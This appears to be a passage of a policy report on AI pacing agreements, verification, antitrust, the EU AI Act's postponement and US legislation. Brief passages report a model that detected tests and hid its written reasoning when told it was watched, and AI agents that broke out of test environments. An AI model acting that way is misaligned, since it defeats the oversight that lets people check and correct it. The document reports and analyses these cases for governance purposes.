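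Only the first step has led to firm promises, from Anthropic and then OpenAI. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. He thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible, shared testing before release was harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement was harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

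Governments responded later that month. Amodei's November essay welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported that the two countries had also agreed to hold talks, with the next exchange due by November. A hotline might stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit what either country may build.

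Four days after that announcement, on 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on audits. According to the Associated Press, it also provides for a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that it is not legally enforceable. Signing in public could still make a breach more embarrassing, especially for a company that sells to the government.

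On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI better. Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with 'perplexity' as key safety metric* reports that he fears AI could, as soon as 2027, speed up its own development faster than monitoring improves. Altman backed the proposal and linked it to the companies' earlier accord to develop safety standards. According to Business Standard, Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it might take effect.

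| Proposal | What the parties promise | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nothing | Nobody | None |
| Amodei's September plan | Access for evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, with limits on pace still to be agreed | The evaluators | Reputation |
| US–China dialogue | A hotline for incidents and further talks | Each government | Diplomatic friction |
| White House accord | Internal controls and outside audits | Boards and auditors | Reputation, with no legal penalty |
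| Pachocki's common limits | Nothing yet | Not specified | Not specified |

None of these agreements yet limits capability or sets a fixed penalty for a breach. In the racing game, release remains the dominant strategy under an agreement without a penalty. Damage to a company's reputation may act as a partial penalty.

### Perplexity as a common limit

Pachocki's proposal comes closest to a rule that rivals could apply to one another, because it uses something they can measure, a language model's log-perplexity. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Assuming natural logarithms, its log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to each token that came next. Better predictions give a lower score, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one-half would score 0.69. Pachocki expects further transformative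 capabilities to appear at scores of about 0.68 to 0.7.

Companies divide text into tokens differently, which complicates a common limit. Davidmanheim (2026) observes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its models' scores. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with −ln(p) values that total 700 for each. If one model divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, their scores are 0.7 and 0.5, so a simple limit would restrict the second model much sooner. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this. OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment was easy and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal.

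Other problems are harder to fix. In the comments on the same post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a developer could worsen its model's perplexity without much harming the abilities it cares about. A limit on pretraining would also not cover later stages of training, where models gain many of their skills. And if developers continued their research during a pause, they could advance suddenly when it ended. Davidmanheim thought perplexity was harder to game than most alternatives but agreed that a limit on pretraining alone would be inadequate.

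The weakest part of the proposal may be its condition for letting developers pass the limit. Pachocki suggests that they could do so once they have, for instance, a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Better monitoring is clearly needed. According to Rodriguez, testers found that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. But the proposal does not say who would decide whether a new monitor was good enough, and developers waiting to resume training would have a strong interest in seeing it approved.

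### How parties could check on one another

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the AI policy researchers Fist, Khan and colleagues urge the American government to speed up work on verification technology, so that parties who distrust each other can still make agreements. They are unsure whether the benefits of pacing AI development outweigh the drawbacks, but they warn that their preferred way of doing it will be impossible without preparation. Three verification methods could complement one another.

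Embedded evaluators are already in use. They are supposed to have offices, badges and company laptops, which would let them see plans and internal records that companies never publish. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post about Anthropic's delay, complains that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see training begin. Embedded evaluators address that complaint. The post also mentions another check: Anthropic disclosed a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

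Evaluators can report only what a company lets them see. Zvi writes that developers have not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect their intellectual property. Few evaluators have everyone's trust, and ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* refers to METR's "monopoly on trust". The problem would be worse for an agreement between the United States and China, since neither government is likely to welcome people chosen by the other into its most sensitive laboratories.

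Compute monitoring relies less on access to people and documents, because training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialized chips. Inspectors can count the chips and measure how much power a data centre draws. Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips occasionally record a trace of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and compare the traces with the training runs the developer declared.

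If a developer has used a fraction f of its chips to break the rule and inspectors examine n chips chosen at random, they will find at least one of the offending chips with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If 1% of the chips were used this way, a sample of 100 gives a 63% chance of detection and a sample of 300 gives 95%. In the racing game, the penalty would have to be above about 1.6 with the smaller sample and just over 1 with the larger one. Inspecting more chips therefore allows a smaller penalty, which matters because states and companies are unlikely to accept a very large one.

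The calculation holds only if inspectors know about all the chips and the traces are genuine. A country could hide chips in an undeclared data centre, or a company could rent them abroad. Inspectors would also need to distinguish forbidden training from permitted work, since developers use the same kinds of chips to serve customers. A fixed cap on compute also becomes less restrictive as training methods improve. If developers learn to train an equally good model with half the compute, they can stay under the old cap while training a model that would previously have needed twice as much compute as the cap allows.

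Hardware locks would, in principle, make some breaches impossible. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers describe how a security module on a chip could stop the chip from working without a valid licence. Parties to an agreement could use a similar module to limit how many chips may work together, and require all parties to sign any change to the limit before a fixed date. This would resemble the savings accounts in the Philippines that locked clients' money until a date they had chosen, except that each party would need its rivals' consent to lift the restriction early.

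Such a lock would not depend on inspectors to catch breaches or courts to punish them. But chips already in use would not have it, so an agreement based on locks would have to wait until those chips were replaced or use other checks for them. A government with its own laboratories might defeat the lock on chips it holds. The module could limit the amount of computation but could not easily detect its purpose, so it might block safety research along with everything else. The parties would also have to agree on who could change the rule ahead of schedule in an emergency.

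### Antitrust law and cartels

An agreement between American developers might be illegal. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, explains that the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal whatever their effects, including those whose only purpose is to restrict output. They judge others by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A court could put an agreement to slow AI development in the first group, and safety arguments would then be unlikely to save it.

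Even the rule of reason might not help much. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected this defence because the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is too dangerous.

The legal risk would fall on firms that kept the agreement. In the racing game, two firms get 3 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race, so they would still prefer the agreement if they each expected less than 2 in fines and damages. But courts generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts, so a firm that broke the agreement might pay no penalty. This is also a problem for Han and colleagues' solution, because they expect legal contracts to enforce the teams' pledges.

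Developers have several ways to reduce the antitrust risk of cooperating on safety. Amodei suggests that the government could act as a mediator or waive antitrust restrictions. Existing law partly protects joint research, and Holland & Knight notes that a court would view a promise to invest together in safety, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently from a promise to slow down together. Each company can also invite evaluators independently, without an agreement between competitors. ABC News reports that Altman said OpenAI did not have to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. These options carry less legal risk for the companies, but the ones that avoid coordination leave each company free to change its mind.

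Competition law is strict about agreements between competitors because they often hurt customers. Developers that agreed to release models less often would spend less on competing, and could say they were doing it for safety. Higher profits would not prove bad faith, since a sincere safety agreement could also raise them.

A narrow agreement would be easier to defend. Rodriguez points out that developers could stop building more powerful models while people kept using existing ones. Developers could still compete on price and service, and an independent body could decide when the exit condition had been met. An agreement that also fixed prices, kept out newcomers or outlasted its safety purpose would look much more like a cartel. Fist and colleagues similarly want any intervention to avoid concentrating power in a few companies or putting the more cautious ones at a disadvantage.

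### How an outsider changes the game

Suppose a third developer stays outside the two firms' agreement and has probability r of releasing a comparable model during the pause. A firm that waits gets 0 if anyone else releases, and a firm that releases gets 1 if anyone else does too. When both members wait, each can expect 3(1 − r). A member that breaks the agreement while the other waits can expect 4(1 − r) + r, which is 1 more for any value of r.

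The outsider therefore does not change the penalty needed to make the members keep their word, but it can make the agreement not worth having. Two members that race each other get 1 each whatever the outsider does. They prefer to wait together only if 3(1 − r) is above 1, so r must be below two-thirds. If r is 0.5, waiting together is worth 1.5, which is still better than racing. If r is 0.8, it is worth only 0.6, and the members would want to end the agreement even if both had kept it. The public might still want the delay, since these figures count only the firms' gains.

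An outsider's chance of catching up depends on how far behind it is and how long the pause lasts. Chinese developers are the outsiders American policymakers worry about most. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk would add about two months to that gap because American companies often keep their best models internal for months. On these figures, an outsider would be unlikely to catch up during a six-week delay but could during a pause of a year or two.

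If American companies slowed down, their lead over Chinese companies might not shrink at the same rate, because Chinese companies make some of their progress by following them. Chinese companies train models on the outputs of stronger ones, a practice called distillation, and use techniques that others have already tested. According to ChinaTalk, the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress estimates that this should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets the Chinese ones recover about half of it.

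If American companies delayed each public release by an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer for new models to learn from, and the gap between them might change little. The delay would not slow the Americans' own progress, so it would do nothing about the dangers of internal deployment. A cap on compute would slow them down, but perhaps by less than people expect. If a 16-fold compute advantage is worth 13 months and each doubling counts equally, an American developer that gave up half its compute would lose a little over three months of its lead.

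ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down without an agreement with China and probably keep its lead. But the estimate of how much distillation matters rests on little evidence, and conditions are changing. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data taken for distillation by 90% to 99%, although it expects attackers to find ways round them. If such defences hold, Chinese companies will fall further behind but depend less on new American models, so each month of an American pause would use up more of the lead.

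An agreement that included China would deal with this more directly, but neither the American nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in slowing down. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump rejected Amodei's September call because "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back China's AI development. China has some reason for suspicion, because Amodei wants to combine international coordination with continued controls on exports to China. Fist and colleagues argue that a larger American lead would give the United States more leverage in negotiations and more time to manage the risks. That lead could also convince China that any limit was meant to keep it in second place.

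### Open-weight models

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which anyone can download and run. No agreement can recall downloaded copies, and users can remove many of the safeguards. Even if every leading American developer kept a dangerous ability out of its products, an open-weight model might offer it some months later. The seven-month lag of Chinese models is an average across many abilities, so it is only a rough guide to that delay. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese models are closest to American ones in coding, which matters for both cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement.

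This objection is strong against agreements that aim to keep an ability out of the world permanently, but weaker against short delays. If frontier developers test their models thoroughly before release, they can find out what open-weight models may be able to do several months later, and give software companies and hospitals time to prepare. Amodei's proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days would fit within a seven-month lag. A longer pause would require open-weight developers to take part, or some way to limit their access to chips.

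## Laws that restrict deployment, and how they hold up under pressure

A law can bind developers that never agreed to it, and courts can enforce it against those that want to stop complying. But the legislature that passed the law, or a later majority, can postpone or repeal it, and the firms it restricts can lobby for that.

### Why governments go back on their plans

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government may abandon its best plan even if it is well informed, wants the best for its citizens and has no present bias. In one of their examples, the best plan for a flood plain is for nobody to live there and for the government to build no dams. But if the government merely announces this plan, people may expect it to protect them once enough houses are standing, so they build there anyway. The government then has to choose between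 a dam and a flooded town, and it builds the dam. Everyone would have been better off if the government had been unable to build dams there.

A ban on a type of AI model could fail in the same way. Suppose a legislature announces that a ban will start in two years. Developers that doubt it will be enforced keep building data centres and signing up customers. When the date arrives, enforcing the ban would put people out of work and cut off hospitals that rely on the model, so the legislature postpones it. Developers that prepared for the ban have lost money, and fewer will believe the next announcement.

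Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules that are hard to change except in an emergency. For example, they suggested that Congress could set economic policy rules that took effect only after two years. A majority could still change a rule, but not in time to act on an immediate temptation.

### Delegating the decision

Another remedy is to give the decision to someone who is less tempted. Economists developed this idea for inflation, using a model that Robert Barro and David Gordon built from Kydland and Prescott's argument. In a simple version, each percentage point of inflation above what people expected gives the government a benefit of 4, because it temporarily creates jobs. Inflation of π per cent also causes harm of π²/2, whether or not people expected it.

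If people expect no inflation, the government does best by choosing 4%, which brings a gain of 16 and a harm of 8. But people can work this out, so they expect 4%. The government then has to deliver 4% just to avoid an unpleasant surprise, which creates no extra jobs and still does the harm of 8. A government that could commit to zero inflation would do no harm.

Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that governments appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. A banker who gives the harm from inflation four times its normal weight chooses inflation of 1%, which reduces the harm to society from 8 to 0.5. But this banker will also do too little about unemployment after an unexpected shock, which is another case of commitment reducing flexibility.

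Early evidence seemed to strongly favour independent central banks. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8% in New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent ones. Countries with independent central banks did not have slower growth or higher unemployment.

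This correlation may exaggerate what independence does. Adam Posen argued that countries where banks and savers strongly oppose inflation are more likely both to have low inflation and to make their central banks independent. In that case, a country without that opposition could copy the law and gain little. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) found that legal independence went with low inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, inflation was more closely related to how often governments replaced the central bank's governor. Carola Binder (2021) found reports of political pressure on about a tenth of 118 central banks in an average year.

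Delegation would probably be harder for AI. Anyone can compare a central bank's target with published figures, but there is no agreed measure of how much danger an AI regulator has prevented. If the regulator holds back a model and nothing goes wrong, critics can say it was too cautious.

### How well governments keep fiscal rules

Fiscal rules, which limit government deficits, debt or spending, are a closer test of whether legislatures can bind themselves, because the politicians who set the rules also have to follow them. Wolf Heinrich Reuter (2015) examined 23 national rules in 11 EU countries and found that governments complied in only about half of the years. Budgets still tended to move towards the limit after a government introduced a rule, which suggests that the rules had some effect.

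It is difficult to prove that the rules caused this, because governments that want to borrow less are more likely to adopt a fiscal rule. Friedrich Heinemann and colleagues (2018) reviewed 30 studies and concluded that fiscal rules do restrain governments, but that the apparent effect is smaller in studies that account for this problem.

Enforcement has been weakest against powerful governments. In 2003 EU finance ministers suspended proceedings against France and Germany for excessive deficits, and two years later the EU loosened the rules. Making a rule harder to change helps, but a large enough majority can still loosen it. Germany's constitution has limited federal borrowing since 2009, and changing it takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers. In March 2025 both chambers voted to exempt most defence spending and to create a €500 billion infrastructure fund outside the limit. The changes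 may have been wise, given the war in Ukraine.

### Five kinds of legal restriction

Laws on AI deployment differ in who has to act before a restriction takes effect, so they also differ in what happens when a regulator is slow or understaffed.

| Legal tool | Who has to act | If the regulator does nothing | Current example | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | The regulator, to find and punish breaches | Firms may ignore the ban | EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent | In force since 2 December 2026 |
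| Approval before release | The developer, to apply, and the regulator, to agree | The product stays off the market | Federal approval of advanced AI in the Sanders–Casar bill | Proposed only |
| Waiting period | Nobody, unless the regulator wants to extend it | The restriction ends on its date | Amodei's 60 to 90 days before a model may help build its successors | Proposed only |
| Power to withdraw a product | The regulator, after release | The product stays on sale | The European Commission's power over general-purpose AI models | In force since August 2026 |
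| Audit duty | The firm, which hires an auditor | Firms may skip the audit | New York City's law on AI hiring tools | In force, with enforcement since 2023 |

These differences affect what firms lobby for. Firms that need approval before release want the regulator to have enough staff to decide quickly, but if the regulator can only withdraw products after release, firms benefit when the regulator is short of money. A waiting period demands the least from a regulator, but nobody learns anything from it unless someone uses the time to test the model.

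New York City's law on AI hiring tools shows how weak an audit requirement can be. Employers that use AI to screen job candidates must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias each year, and must publish a summary of the results. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published an audit. The law may not have applied to some of the others, but it largely lets employers decide whether they are covered. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcers had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors reviewing the same companies found at least 17 possible breaches.

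### What the EU postponed and what it kept

The EU's AI Act is the best test so far of how a broad AI law holds up under pressure, because companies and governments pushed for changes before most of it applied. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules had different start dates. The EU amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply.

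| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight bans, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Labels for chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 | Unchanged, apart from four extra months for existing systems to add machine-readable marks |
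| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

For some products, the postponement is closer to an exemption. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. The amendment clarifies that this holds for every copy of a model once one unit has been lawfully sold or put into use. A company that launches a CV-screening tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without meeting the new requirements, though this would be harder if its customers were public authorities.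 This gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline, and the postponement gives them 16 more months to do so.

The amendment loosened other rules permanently. Companies must now support AI literacy among their staff but do not have to ensure that anyone reaches a particular level. The EU also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which is one of the tests for whether AI in a product is high-risk. It moved machinery out of the direct scope of the high-risk rules as well.

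The new ban went in the other direction. According to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), the European Parliament added it during negotiations, and it was not in the Commission's proposal. It covers systems intended to produce the forbidden images, as well as general image generators that people can foreseeably and repeatedly use for this if the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. A provider may still develop the technical ability to produce such images and sell the system for other purposes. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists this as the ninth prohibited practice, alongside the eight already in effect.

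### Late standards or lobbying

The EU's official reason for the delay is that companies lacked the technical standards they needed. These standards describe how to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and a company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these documents in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended one in August 2025, and the first standard came out only in October 2026. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

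Critics of the delay attribute it to lobbying, and the sequence of events supports them. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause. Within days, a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause, but in November the Commission proposed one for high-risk systems. The Trump administration was also pressing the EU to relax its digital rules. Technology companies were spending €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence.

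Both explanations are partly right. The companies also asked the EU to pause the rules for general-purpose AI models, which matter most to frontier developers, and the EU refused. If lobbying had decided everything, those rules would probably have been paused too. But late standards cannot explain why the EU weakened the literacy duty or moved machinery out of scope. Companies also supply many of the experts who write the standards, so the firms covered by a law that depends on standards have some influence over when it can start.

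The standards explanation also fails to satisfy some people who wanted lighter rules. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that a delay does not fix this. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". If she is right, companies will have the same reasons to ask for another delay in 2027.

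The Commission had wanted the high-risk rules to start once standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The final version kept the dates but dropped the condition that standards be ready. Legal 500 concludes that companies should not plan on a further extension. But companies that prepared for August 2026 have just seen unprepared companies save money. Kydland and Prescott would expect a government to lose credibility this way. Their two-year rule would have kept the August 2026 deadline in place, because the July amendment could not have taken effect until 2028. It would also have forced companies to meet requirements for which no standard existed.

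### Enforcement of the AI Act so far

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Office can demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Three per cent is about 11 days' sales, so a company might accept the fine if releasing early was worth more. An order to withdraw a model would be harder to treat as a business expense.

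The office used its powers within a month. On 29 August it sent legally binding requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

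In the autumn the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had broken out of test environments. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings as early as that month, though these might slip to January. Four months after enforcement began, the Commission had only sent requests for information, according to a spokesperson.

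These cases also expose a gap in the Act, which exempts research on models that are not yet on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules would not be applied during testing but would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on sale. Even on its own reading, the Commission could act only after a model escaped, so the Act does little to restrict internal deployment, where the incidents began.

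Enforcement of the bans depends mostly on national authorities. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the first bans have applied since February 2025, but enforcement can begin in practice only once each member state has set up its authority. The deadline for doing so was August 2026. For those 18 months, companies that broke the bans faced little risk of a penalty from an AI regulator. In an open letter summarized by Uuk, advocacy groups ask the EU to be ready to go as far as fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to check developers' claims itself, because the strictest duties depend on what developers declare.

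### The Sanders–Casar bill

The strictest proposal in the United States is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders introduced in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026 and Casar introduced in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day. The Standard reports that the bill would impose a pause during which developers could not train, modify or fine-tune advanced AI systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. After the pause, they would need federal approval to deploy one. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and others could be banned from the industry for ten years. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compares the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons and says that companies would face "the corporate death penalty".

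An advanced system generally means one trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, the same threshold the AI Act uses to presume that a model poses systemic risks. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would perform that many in about 29 days. Epoch had counted more than 30 models above this level by the middle of 2025, so the pause would cover many models besides the newest frontier ones.

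The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set its safety rules. This condition is easier to verify than a developer's confidence in its own safeguards, but it depends on politics as much as on safety. Congress could prolong the pause by refusing to fund the department, and a president who opposed the pause could quickly staff the department with people who would write lenient rules. The secretary would adjust the compute threshold every year and, as the head of a cabinet department, would answer to the president, so the bill lacks the independence that Rogoff's remedy relies on.

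A ban on modifying advanced systems could leave faults in models that people already use, unless it made an exception for repairs, because developers often correct dangerous behaviour by retraining a model.

The permanent ban has a vaguer boundary than the pause. In the sponsors' summary, it covers systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. In their later press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, it covers systems that exceed human abilities across most domains. A developer could argue that its model only matches human abilities, which would put it under the first definition but outside the second. Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity, and a regulator would need to establish that capability without letting the disempowerment happen.

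The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Each chamber referred its version to a committee, and neither chamber has passed the bill.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay outlines a less drastic law, but he has not published a draft bill. Diario TI describes the law's five elements in detail. Developers would assess a new frontier model's risks at the start of training or internal use and again at release, and would have to report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would check models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, and regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use. Every frontier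 developer would also have to admit embedded evaluators, an arrangement modelled on bank supervision.

The fourth element is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. For 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models, except in safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. This is four to six times as long as Anthropic's 14-day rule. The restriction would end unless the agency acted to extend it, so it would lapse if the agency was overloaded or under political pressure.

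The fifth element would stop developers from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds until safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute, and would have a qualified agency set the thresholds. He gives no figures, so nobody can yet say how often the rule would block a model's training or deployment.

Anthropic might gain from such a law, since a wait that applied to every leading developer would stop rivals from overtaking a company that was already being careful. But some of Amodei's proposals would make things harder for Anthropic. He wants states to be free to set stricter rules than the federal government in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause even if they have complied with the law. Zvi agrees on both points, but doubts that mandatory tests and audits would have much force unless the law also set out what happens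 when a model fails them.

Casar responded to the essay by saying "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," according to Common Dreams. His bill would stop the most advanced development before the detailed rules are written, which risks stopping useful work unnecessarily. Amodei's law would let development continue until a test result or threshold triggered intervention, so it could miss a danger that nobody has learned to test for.

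### Executive orders and state laws

The Trump administration has tried to limit regulation by both the states and the federal government. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump responded in December with an executive order that told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state laws in court. The order also threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade judges or Congress, or make the law expensive for the state to keep. A year later, the Associated Press still described a growing patchwork of state standards.

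Another order, Executive Order 14409, rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, according to The Standard. The administration prefers voluntary arrangements. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that Trump signed an order in June 2026 creating a process for developers to voluntarily share frontier models with the government before release.

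A later president could revoke Trump's orders as quickly as Trump revoked President Biden's. In 2023 Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

State laws are harder to undo, but the main ones on frontier AI rely on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. It does not require an independent audit, and its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is trivial for the largest developers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties.

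A disclosure law may also encourage companies to write two sets of rules. Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and takes this as a sign that a company can submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". The reason may be innocent, since lawyers usually advise clients to promise regulators only what they are certain to deliver. But the legally binding document may then require less of the company than the one it can rewrite at will.

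States have also considered compulsory audits. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required large developers to hire independent auditors every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after opposition from much of the industry. SB 53 is its weaker successor. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a group that supports audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that new state laws are adding to the pressure on Congress to act.

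### Prospects in the next Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres, according to surveys in the *Financial Times* cited by Uuk's newsletter. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs in the new Congress, which sits from January 2027.

The change of control improves the chances of a federal AI law more than the chances of a pause. The Associated Press found in December that leading proposals include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models and compulsory incident reports. Some lawmakers also want developers to keep a "kill switch" that could stop their systems after a breach. Some Republicans support legislation, and ExecutiveGov reports that a bipartisan group of ten House members asked their leaders in September to speed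 up work on AI bills. But lawmakers have not agreed which of these ideas to put in a final bill, or whether it should override state laws.

Most bills need 60 of 100 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a presidential veto. Trump has resisted anything that might slow the AI industry. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that Democrats might do better to build on the White House's legislative framework from March, which covers subjects such as child protection and electricity prices. Such a bill could pass without restricting frontier deployment.

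The obstacles that make a strict law hard to pass would also make it hard to repeal. A later majority would face the same filibuster and possibly a veto, although it could still cut the regulator's budget or press the regulator to grant exceptions.

### Bans on facial recognition that lawmakers loosened

Bans on police use of facial recognition can be loosened when demand returns. New Orleans banned its police from using the technology in December 2020, when many Americans were worried about surveillance and racial bias. Murders then rose sharply, and the police and the mayor asked for the ban to be lifted. In July 2022 the city council voted 4 to 2 to let the police use facial recognition to investigate violent crimes.

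Virginia loosened its restriction even faster. In 2021 its legislature barred local police from using facial recognition without the legislature's specific permission. A year later it passed a law allowing the technology for a list of purposes, provided the software was at least 98% accurate across demographic groups in federal tests.

The new laws kept some safeguards, and lawmakers could reasonably have decided that the original bans were too broad, so these changes were not simply a surrender to demand. But the change in New Orleans brought few visible benefits at first. Politico reported in 2023 that police had run 15 searches in about ten months, leading to one arrest. Police did not follow even the looser rule. In 2025 *The Washington Post* revealed that officers had been receiving automatic alerts from a private network of facial recognition cameras for two years, although the 2022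 ordinance allowed only searches for specific suspects.

Police can also get round a ban that lawmakers leave in place. The same newspaper found in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin, two cities with bans, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. Restricting one city's police does little if a neighbouring force can run the searches, and restrictions on a single AI developer have the same weakness if customers can get the same ability from a rival.

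### What the surviving rules have in common

The EU rules that kept their original dates were ones that companies could follow without waiting for technical standards. A company can stop selling a social scoring system without a standard, but makers of hiring tools could credibly say that nobody had yet told them how to comply. A law that sets out its own requirements therefore gives firms one less argument for delay. The rules for general-purpose AI had no official standards in 2026 either, but the Commission had published a code of practice that developers could follow in the meantime.

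Rules also seem to hold up better once they are in effect. The first EU bans had applied for 17 months when the EU amended the Act, so firms had already had to adapt. By contrast, the EU dropped the original start date for the high-risk rules before anyone had to follow them. This protection is limited, since New Orleans loosened a ban that had been in effect for about 19 months.

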